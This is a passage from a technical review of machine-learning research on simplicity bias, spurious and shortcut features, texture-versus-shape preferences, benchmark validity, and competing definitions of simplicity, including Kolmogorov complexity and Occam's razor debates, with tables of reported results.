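One possible reason is that tables rarely record every cause. Suppose 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers develop a disease, but the table does not record who smokes. If 20% of people smoke in the first region, a model trained there will predict an average risk of 14%. In a second region where 60% smoke, the true average is 22%, so the model's prediction is too low even though smoking has the same effect in both regions. Stained fingers do not cause the disease, but if they are an equally reliable sign of smoking in both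 regions, a model that uses them will predict the right risk in each.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) makes a related reply. Several of the features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal changed their relation to the outcome between domains, while some non-causal features kept theirs. On this view, the experiment doesn't refute the theory of causal generalization, because these datasets violate its assumptions.

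Both sides agree that a non-causal feature can be a core feature in the sense used here, because its relation to the label can survive the shift. The results provide little evidence about simplicity bias itself, because Nastl and Hardt varied which columns a model received, and a rule based on a few causes may be more complex than a rule based on many other columns.

### Do image networks prefer texture?

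Texture is a well-known natural example of a shortcut. In an experiment published in 2018, Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet usually classified these images by texture, whereas people classified them by shape. Many researchers concluded that these networks have a built-in preference for texture.

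In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found three problems with this test. The textures included colours and pieces of outline. They filled the background as well as the object, so the texture covered a larger area than the shape. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each image into a grid of nine squares and shuffled them. Using 36 squares disrupted the shapes of parts as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the image to grey. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

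| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 depended most on local shape. The same architecture depended on it much less after modern training, so the architecture alone does not determine this dependence. These results count against a general preference for texture and fit Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, in which networks favoured shape over texture when both predicted the label.

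The size of the difference is less certain, because the changes were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues checked 800 images and found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture by their measure, while shuffling 36 squares left only 18% of the shape. Part of the gap between 79.5% and 27.6% may therefore reflect how much information each change removed. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, which may hurt a network's performance independently of the lost shape.

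The preferred feature also varied between domains. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Texture may well be the core feature there, since it can distinguish a field from a residential area.

A stronger preference for shape does not guarantee better OOD performance either. In an experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues, a network with standard training classified by shape in 31.0% of the images where its answer matched either the shape or the texture. Retraining with JTT, which gives more weight to the network's earlier mistakes, raised this to 39.9%. But average accuracy on a set of unusually difficult natural photographs went from 32.6% to 30.7%, a difference within the margin of error.

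### Failures between hospitals

Medical images provide the clearest evidence of real harm. In the Camelyon17 dataset, a network has to decide whether small images of tissue show a tumour. The training images come from three hospitals and the OOD test images from another. Vasudeva and colleagues' standard networks scored 97.3% in training and 66.5% on images from the new hospital.

Camelyon17 is also one of the exceptions that Miller and colleagues found to the straight line. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The large differences remained after the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model.

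These numbers do not show whether the cause is new kinds of input or a changed correlation, which *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) calls diversity shift and correlation shift. Miller and colleagues attribute the shift in Camelyon17 largely to differences in how hospitals stain and scan tissue. A network could fail on an unfamiliar stain even if it had never used the stain to predict tumours. Strong data augmentation made the results less variable, which suggests that sensitivity to appearance is part of the problem, but this is compatible with either kind of shift.

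The colour of a slide may also contain both core and spurious information. Burgert and colleagues note that doctors often use colour to interpret tissue, but colour also varies with the staining method. Removing colour entirely could discard signs of disease along with signs of which hospital the slide came from.

The pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital is a better example of a shortcut than the tissue images, because researchers know what information it used. Bell and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zech and others for this kind of failure on chest X-rays. The earlier table also has large differences between groups on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, with a standard deviation of 31.5 points. These differences are within one dataset, so they don't measure transfer between hospitals. The best method on CheXpert gives rare labels more weight, so an uneven mix of labels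 may explain some of the differences.

### Are real spurious features simpler?

Shah and colleagues had only assumed that spurious features are usually simpler. Vasudeva and colleagues tested this by training a small model to predict each feature separately. They call a feature simple if a model much smaller than those normally used for the task can learn it well. They used a linear classifier for the coloured digits and a shallow image network for the photographs.

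| Dataset | Small model predicting the spurious feature (%) | Small model predicting the core feature (%) | Usual model predicting the core feature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 100 | 86.6 | 96.7 |
| Waterbirds | 78.4 | 60.4 | 96.2 |
| CelebA | 88.3 | 84.3 | Not tested |

The spurious feature was clearly simpler in the first two datasets, where the correlation was created by design. In CelebA, where it was not, the small model predicted gender only slightly better than hair colour, and Vasudeva and colleagues consider the two about equally complex. The only dataset with an undesigned correlation therefore gives little support to the claim that spurious features are simpler.

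They also trained the small models on the actual tasks. On the coloured digits, the small model scored 84.9% in training and 10.7% after the shift, almost exactly what a rule based on colour would score. On Waterbirds, it scored 93.3% in training and 54.9% on a test in which backgrounds and birds were unrelated. Both results show that small models do rely on the spurious feature when it is simple and predictive.

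The same paper lists seven datasets in which spurious features "seem simpler", and calls them representative. They include the three above, two text datasets, Camelyon17 and a census dataset whose correlations researchers had altered. All seven are established benchmarks for robustness or fairness. Bell and colleagues point out that designers typically build benchmarks for spurious correlations so that standard training does badly on some groups. The seven datasets are therefore a biased sample, like the famous failures.

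Building benchmarks only from datasets where standard training fails can greatly overrepresent spurious features that are simpler than the core feature. Suppose 1,000 datasets each have one spurious feature, and it is simpler than the core feature in half of them. Suppose also that standard training fails on 80% of the datasets where the spurious feature is simpler (400) and on 5% of the others (25). If researchers turn only these failures into benchmarks, the spurious feature will be simpler in 94% of the benchmarks.

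In a 2023 preprint, Vasudeva and colleagues defined spurious features as simple features that are reasonably correlated with the label, which risked making the claim that spurious features are simple true by definition. In the published version, they treat this claim as an assumption, which can be false, and acknowledge that reducing simplicity bias is not always desirable.

Their remedy provides another test. They first train a small model, then the final network, with a penalty on information that the network's predictions share with the small model's predictions beyond what the label explains. If the method works by reducing the network's reliance on simple spurious features, it should help most where those features are much simpler than the core ones.

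| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, standard → with the penalty (%) | Average accuracy, standard → with the penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 → 84.3 | 97.3 → 88.6 |
| CelebA | 47.2 → 75.3 | 95.6 → 84.5 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 → 71.5 | 82.4 → 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 → 74.8 | 92.6 → 84.2 |

Vasudeva and colleagues write that the method does not help much on CelebA, and they attribute this to gender and hair colour being similarly complex. The method does look weak there next to JTT, which reached 81.1%, but its gain over standard training was 28.1 points, the largest of the four datasets. This suggests that a network can benefit from avoiding a small model's predictions even when the spurious feature is hardly simpler than the intended one. It may be enough that the small model uses the spurious feature.

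On Camelyon17, the penalty raised accuracy at the new hospital from 66.5% to 77.9%. This is consistent with a harmful simple feature, but the uncertainty is large, at 7.7 points. Also, nobody measured separately how easy the hospital and the tumour were to recognize.

### Benchmarks that disagree

Bell and colleagues found that benchmarks for spurious correlations often favour different remedies, which suggests that they don't all measure the same problem. In published results for 22 methods, DFR, the last-layer retraining method proposed by Kirichenko and colleagues, was the best on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, another method came first on Waterbirds, so even the ranking on a single benchmark is not very stable.

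The K values may explain this. K is negative on NICO++, which means that giving rare groups more weight made the network less accurate on the worst group. Spurious correlations are probably not the main difficulty there, so a remedy for them has little to correct.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others that have a similar K. A benchmark based on ImageNet backgrounds met none of the three, and accuracy on it varied by only 0.65 points between groups. MultiNLI met the first two but not the third, and Bell and colleagues point out that its creators designed it for another purpose.

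The third requirement depends on K being the right measure of similarity, and the comparison involves only a few datasets. The cutoffs are also a matter of judgement. The ImageNet benchmark failed the second requirement with a spread of 2.16 points between methods, while another benchmark passed with 2.96.

Bell and colleagues suggest choosing whichever method did best on the benchmark with the closest K. This gave the best result on five of eight datasets. On Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from different regions of the world, the chosen method reached 59.25% worst-group accuracy, only slightly above the 58.65% of the method with the best average over all benchmarks. Success on Waterbirds or coloured digits is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a new dataset, even if that dataset contains spurious correlations.

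### Features that nobody has listed

Worst-group accuracy and K both require someone to have recorded the relevant feature. Suppose researchers balance a set of portraits by gender and hair colour, but blond people more often posed in bright studios. A network that uses the lighting could do equally well on all four recorded groups and still fail on outdoor photographs. A good worst-group score therefore shows robustness only to changes in the recorded features.

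Experiments on a trained network, such as Burgert and colleagues' removal of colour, can show that the network relies on a particular feature but cannot rule out that it uses others too. Features in photographs also overlap, so a change meant to remove one usually alters others.

A network's accuracy under a real shift doesn't show whether it learned its features because they were simple. If accuracy drops, either something the network depended on has changed or the inputs are unlike those in training, and the drop alone doesn't show which. Stable accuracy shows only that the features the network used still worked under that shift.

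To estimate how often simplicity bias does harm, researchers would have to sample datasets without knowing whether standard training fails on them, then measure how hard each known feature is to learn and track how its relation to the label changes under real distribution shifts. Burgert and colleagues compared 15 datasets from three fields without selecting them for their failures, but they measured which features networks use, not how hard those features are to learn or whether they remain reliable. A broader survey would still miss features that people cannot easily name. These are probably complex more often than simple, and they could be core or spurious, so it is hard to predict which way omitting them would bias the estimate.

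## Whether "simple" can be defined without the task

A survey of that kind would need a measure of how simple each feature is. Researchers have used at least seven, and some risk making the central claim, that networks learn simple features first, true by definition. If "simple" means "learned first", no experiment could contradict that claim. Nam and colleagues came close to this circularity when they inferred which feature was easier mostly from which one did harm.

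To avoid circularity, a researcher has to fix the measure before training the network and use it to predict which feature the network will rely on. The prediction must also be able to fail. Murali and colleagues measured prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its answer settles, separately for each picture, and one of their six predictions failed. A measure chosen after seeing the result is unlikely to fail. If seven unrelated measures ranked two features at random, at least one would agree with the result 127 times out of 128.

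A measure can pass this test and still explain little. Marty and colleagues measured how quickly a network learned each feature on its own, and this predicted when their networks would switch features. But it does not explain why one feature takes fewer examples to learn than another. They note that their description length depends on the learner, which may have any amount of prior knowledge about the task built in.

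### Seven measures compared

| Measure | Used by | Depends on the data? | Depends on the architecture? | Depends on the training procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces in a decision boundary | Shah and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Compressibility of outputs | Mingard and colleagues | Only on the list of inputs and its order | No | No |
| Total variation | Teney and colleagues | Yes | Only through the function | Only through the function |
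| Frequency ratio | Chang and colleagues | Yes | Only through the function | Only through the function |
| Sum of squared weights | Ge and colleagues | Only through training | Yes | Yes |
| Examples needed to learn | Marty and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction depth | Murali and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The number of boundary pieces depends on the data, though not on a network. A slab feature with five alternating intervals takes four thresholds, but one would be enough if all the examples came from two neighbouring intervals.

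To measure compressibility, Mingard and colleagues list a function's outputs for all 128 inputs in a fixed order and compress the list. In ordinary counting order, a function that copies the first bit of its input gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. If the inputs were scrambled, the same function would give an irregular list. They report that other complexity measures give similar results, so their conclusions probably do not depend on this choice.

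The sum of squared weights depends on a network's particular weights as well as the function it computes. A ReLU unit with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 computes the same function as one with weights of 10 and 0.1, but the squares sum to 2 for the first and 100.01 for the second. Taking the smallest sum with which a given architecture can produce the function avoids this problem, but the result still depends on the architecture.

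Total variation has a similar weakness. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten makes its total variation ten times as large without changing any of its decisions. Chang and colleagues therefore argue that measures based on changes in output cannot distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. The frequency ratio avoids this problem because both of the sensitivities it compares grow by the same factor. When Chang and colleagues smoothed ResNet-50, the ratio rose by about half, while their adaptation of total variation stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. Teney and colleagues had found that total variation correlates closely with a frequency-based measure in much smaller networks. Measures that agree on small networks therefore may not agree on large ones.

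For natural images, even simplicity measures that are defined without a network require one in practice. Nobody can write down the function that recognizes a waterbird, so a researcher who wants to know its total variation has to train a network to recognize waterbirds and measure that network's total variation instead. The result depends on the network's architecture and training.

### Parity is both simple and complex

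The table compares three functions of seven binary inputs. The first copies the first input. The second is parity, which is one when the number of ones in the input is odd and zero otherwise. The third is a typical random function, whose output for each of the 128 possible inputs is a zero or a one chosen by coin toss. The table also gives each function's degree, as Abbe and colleagues define it, with the two binary values written as 1 and −1.

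| Function | Description | Inputs (of 7) whose flip changes the output | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first input | One instruction | 1 | 1 |
| Parity | A short loop | 7 | 7 |
| Typical random function | A list of about 128 bits | 3.5 on average | Usually 7 |

Parity is far simpler than a random function by program length once there are more than a few inputs. With 20 inputs, a random function takes about a million bits, while the program for parity is hardly longer than it is for a few inputs. But parity is the most complex function by sensitivity, which measures how often a small change to the input changes the output, and is twice as complex as a random function. Total variation is closely related to sensitivity because it adds up the changes in output along a path.

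Networks seem to follow sensitivity more than program length here. Qiu and colleagues found that parities of larger groups are much harder to learn, although the program is about equally short for any group size. So a network's preference for simple functions is not a preference for short programs in general. A related reason, given by Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, is that a transformer does a limited amount of computation on each input, so it cannot run many of the short algorithms that would generalize well.

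A function's simplicity also depends on how its inputs are represented. As in the example of a pretrained representation, a product of several inputs can become a single input, which lowers the product's sensitivity and degree. Program length changes much less if a short program converts one set of inputs into the other.

### The invariance theorem

Kolmogorov complexity has the strongest claim to being independent of the task. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

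|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof starts with an interpreter that runs V's programs on U, which exists because a universal computer can simulate any other. Putting this interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for x on U, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter, which does not depend on x.

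Comparing two features involves two such lengths, so changing the computer can change the gap between them by up to 2c. If c is 1,000 bits, a feature that is simpler by 5,000 bits on one computer will also be simpler on the other, but a feature that is simpler by only 300 bits may not be.

Such a reversal is easy to construct. In an earlier example, the spurious model took 100 bits and the robust one 400. Suppose a new language uses the single symbol 0 for the robust model, and runs any program from the old language when it is preceded by a 1. The robust model now takes 1 bit and the spurious one 101. The theorem allows this because the interpreter for the new language, written in the old one, has to contain the robust model. The new language can express everything the old one could, and the mathematics gives no reason to treat the old one as the right choice.

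How much the choice of language matters depends on whether one feature predicts better than the other. In the same case, the robust model overtook the spurious one at 2,000 examples, but would do so at 3,000 in a language that widened the gap to 450 bits. The choice of language changes when the learner switches to the robust model, but not whether it eventually does. If both features predict every label equally well, as in Shah and colleagues' main experiments, the choice of language alone can determine which feature counts as simpler.

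The constant hardly matters for a whole dataset, because a thousand bits spread over a million labels is a thousandth of a bit per label. Claims about the complexity of large datasets are therefore much safer than claims about which of two features is simpler.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem is a standard objection to any general preference for simplicity. In Wolpert's 1996 version, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible binary classification problems. By this measure, the strongly biased, weakly biased and unbiased learners that Mingard and colleagues compared would all do equally badly.

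Goldblum and colleagues accept the theorem but reject its relevance, because it gives every possible labelling equal weight. Nearly all labellings look random. The probability that a random string of bits can be shortened by 100 bits or more is at most 2^−99. They point out that, under equal weighting, someone who has seen a million ones in a row would have to consider zero and one equally likely to come next.

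Real data, by contrast, have structure that compression can exploit. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large set of Amazon reviews to 393.2 MB, but the same data took 836.7 MB when shuffled before compression. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 GB in its original order and 9.69 GB when shuffled. They also used trained networks to compress the labels of image and tabular datasets. In most cases, the compressed labels and the network together took far fewer bits than sending the labels directly.

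Their argument also needs networks to share this preference across very different tasks. They turned tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images with one pixel per column, and trained image networks on them. These networks are designed for patterns among neighbouring pixels, which mean nothing in such images, yet they generalized well. A bound based on compressing the networks accounted for most of their accuracy. In its simplest form, the bound holds with probability 1 − δ and is

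test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the length in bits of the rule and n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a 100-bit rule can do at most about 6 percentage points worse on new data than in training, and a 1,000-bit rule about 19 points worse. These figures apply only if the new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

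This is good evidence that a general preference for simplicity helps in distribution. The evidence does not carry over to OOD cases, and Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish problems on which a learner generalizes badly from OOD test samples on which a model fails. In the MNIST-CIFAR images, for example, the digit and the vehicle each give a short description of the training labels. After an experimenter scrambles the digits, the vehicles still give a short description of the test labels, so the data remain compressible, but the network fails.

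Part of the argument still holds. If the labels after a shift also follow some short rule, a learner can disregard the enormous number of irregular functions that fit its training data. This helps a great deal when only one short rule remains, as with Ge and colleagues' cube, where treating each coordinate separately gave the right answers at the unseen corners. But it doesn't help the learner choose between two short rules that both fit.

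### Criticism of Occam's razor

In 1999, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos distinguished two versions of Occam's razor. Under the first, people should prefer the simpler of two models that do equally well on new data, because simplicity is desirable in itself. He considered this essentially correct, as a preference for models that people can understand. Under the second, the simpler of two models that do equally well in training will probably do better on new data. He argued that this is unfounded as a universal principle and also fails as a practical rule of thumb. To avoid overfitting, he proposed using knowledge of the particular subject.

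The learning bound above does not refute Domingos, because it favours short rules only because there are few of them. Someone could list 2^100 extremely complicated rules before seeing any data and give each a 100-bit code, its position on the list. The bound would be exactly as good for these rules as for 100-bit programs. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* likewise accepts the theorem but not the argument for Occam's razor that people base on it. Abu-Mostafa also notes in *Learning From Data* that people think of simplicity as a property of one hypothesis, while the proofs use the complexity of a whole set of hypotheses.

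*Beyond Occam's Razor* attributes the razor's poor performance largely to its neglect of how a learner searches. A rule chosen in advance has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching 20 coin tosses by luck, so a match is strong evidence for the rule. But someone who tries a million rules should expect about one to match by luck. The same rule, with the same length, could succeed in both cases, but it deserves much less trust in the second.

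Webb presented experimental results as further evidence against the usefulness of Occam's razor. The experiments made decision trees more complex without changing their performance on the training data, by assuming that similar objects probably belong to the same class. Whether the results count against the razor may depend on how complexity is measured, however. The added branches make a tree more complex, but the assumption behind them resembles the preference for smooth functions that many researchers call simplicity bias.

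The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg uses statistical learning theory to give a qualified justification of Occam's razor, combining arguments from both sides of the debate, including those of Domingos. None of this debate is specifically about distribution shift. But if there is no special reason to expect a short rule to be right on data from the same source, there is even less reason to expect it to be right on data from a different one.

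### Distrusting solutions that are too simple

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) go further in *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*. They accept Occam's razor as a sensible general policy but distrust very simple solutions to problems that have taken evolution and engineers a long time to solve. If a low-capacity network does almost as well as a large one, they treat this as a warning that the solution may rely on a shortcut.

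They tried this on coloured digits with a linear classifier as the small network and a 56-layer image classifier as the large one.

| Training images | Test images | Small network (%) | Large network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | Ordinary digits | 90.8 | 99.6 |
| Coloured digits | Coloured digits | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| Coloured digits | Ordinary digits | 61.7 | 38.4 |

Adding colour narrowed the gap between the networks from 8.8 points to 2.9, which is the warning sign of a shortcut. But the small network reached 90.8% without any added shortcut, so its success alone is not evidence of one. It also did better than the large network once the colour was removed, whereas one would expect it to do worse if low capacity made a network depend more on shortcuts. Both networks' scores after the colour was removed varied a lot between runs.

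The sign was clearer on photographs from 200 classes. The small network scored 8.5% on the ordinary photographs but 70.1% when each class had its own artificial texture. After training with the textures, both networks did no better than chance on ordinary photographs.

In their main experiment, Dagaev and colleagues used the small network to correct the large one. They took all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and added a shortcut to 30% of the training images. In one version it was a line of three pixels, red for one class and blue for the other. In another it was a faint pattern of noise, different for each class. They trained a small network with a single convolutional layer, then gave each image x with label y the weight

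w = 1 − p(y|x)

where p(y|x) is the small network's probability for the correct label. An image that the small network classifies with 95% confidence gets a weight of 0.05, a tenth of the weight of one on which it is undecided. The large network then trained on the weighted images.

With ordinary training, the large network did very well on test images with the usual shortcut and badly on images with the shortcut of the opposite class. With the weights, its accuracy was similarly high on both and on images without a shortcut, though its ordinary accuracy fell slightly. The method worked much less well when Dagaev and colleagues computed the weights from a second large network instead. Weights from the small network predicted whether a training image contained a shortcut with about 91% accuracy. Weights from the large network did so with 70% accuracy, no better than always answering "no shortcut",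 since 70% of the images had none.

The method depends on these images, which have no shortcut. If every image contained an equally easy shortcut, as in Shah and colleagues' data, the small network would give them all about the same low weight. Training divides the weights in each batch by their sum, so the weighting would have almost no effect.

The benefit was larger for pairs of classes that were harder to tell apart. On easy pairs such as frogs and ships, the small network may have learned some of the core features, in which case the weights made the large network less likely to use them. Dagaev and colleagues acknowledge that no simple procedure guarantees the right small network, and that the choice depends partly on one's beliefs about the structure of the world. Their definition of "too simple" therefore depends on the task.

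Their assumption is compatible with that of Goldblum and colleagues, because real labels can be far simpler than random ones without following the simplest rule that fits. For example, sending the CIFAR-10 training labels without a model takes about 166,000 bits. A 10,000-bit rule that predicted them all would be far shorter, but still 500 times as long as a 20-bit shortcut.

### Statements that survive a change of measure

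Large differences in simplicity usually appear whichever measure is used. Digits are simpler than small photographs by both prediction depth and prequential code length, and small networks also learn them more accurately. So the way Shah and colleagues defined simplicity does not explain their finding that networks relied on the simpler half of the MNIST-CIFAR images. Mingard and colleagues obtained similar results with several measures, so the finding that ordinary random networks favour functions much simpler than a typical one also seems not to depend on the definition.

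When differences in simplicity are smaller or less obvious, what counts as simpler often depends on the measure. This is true for the smoothed CLIP models, modular addition, and the two features that Hermann and colleagues scaled differently. Whether a spurious feature does harm only if it is simpler also depends on the measure.

Simplicity can therefore be defined without a task or learner, but only up to a constant, and this definition is poor at predicting which of two similarly simple features a particular network will prefer. The measures that predict this better, such as the number of examples needed, depend on the network and the data. None of the seven measures identifies the core feature, because which feature is core depends on the distribution shift.
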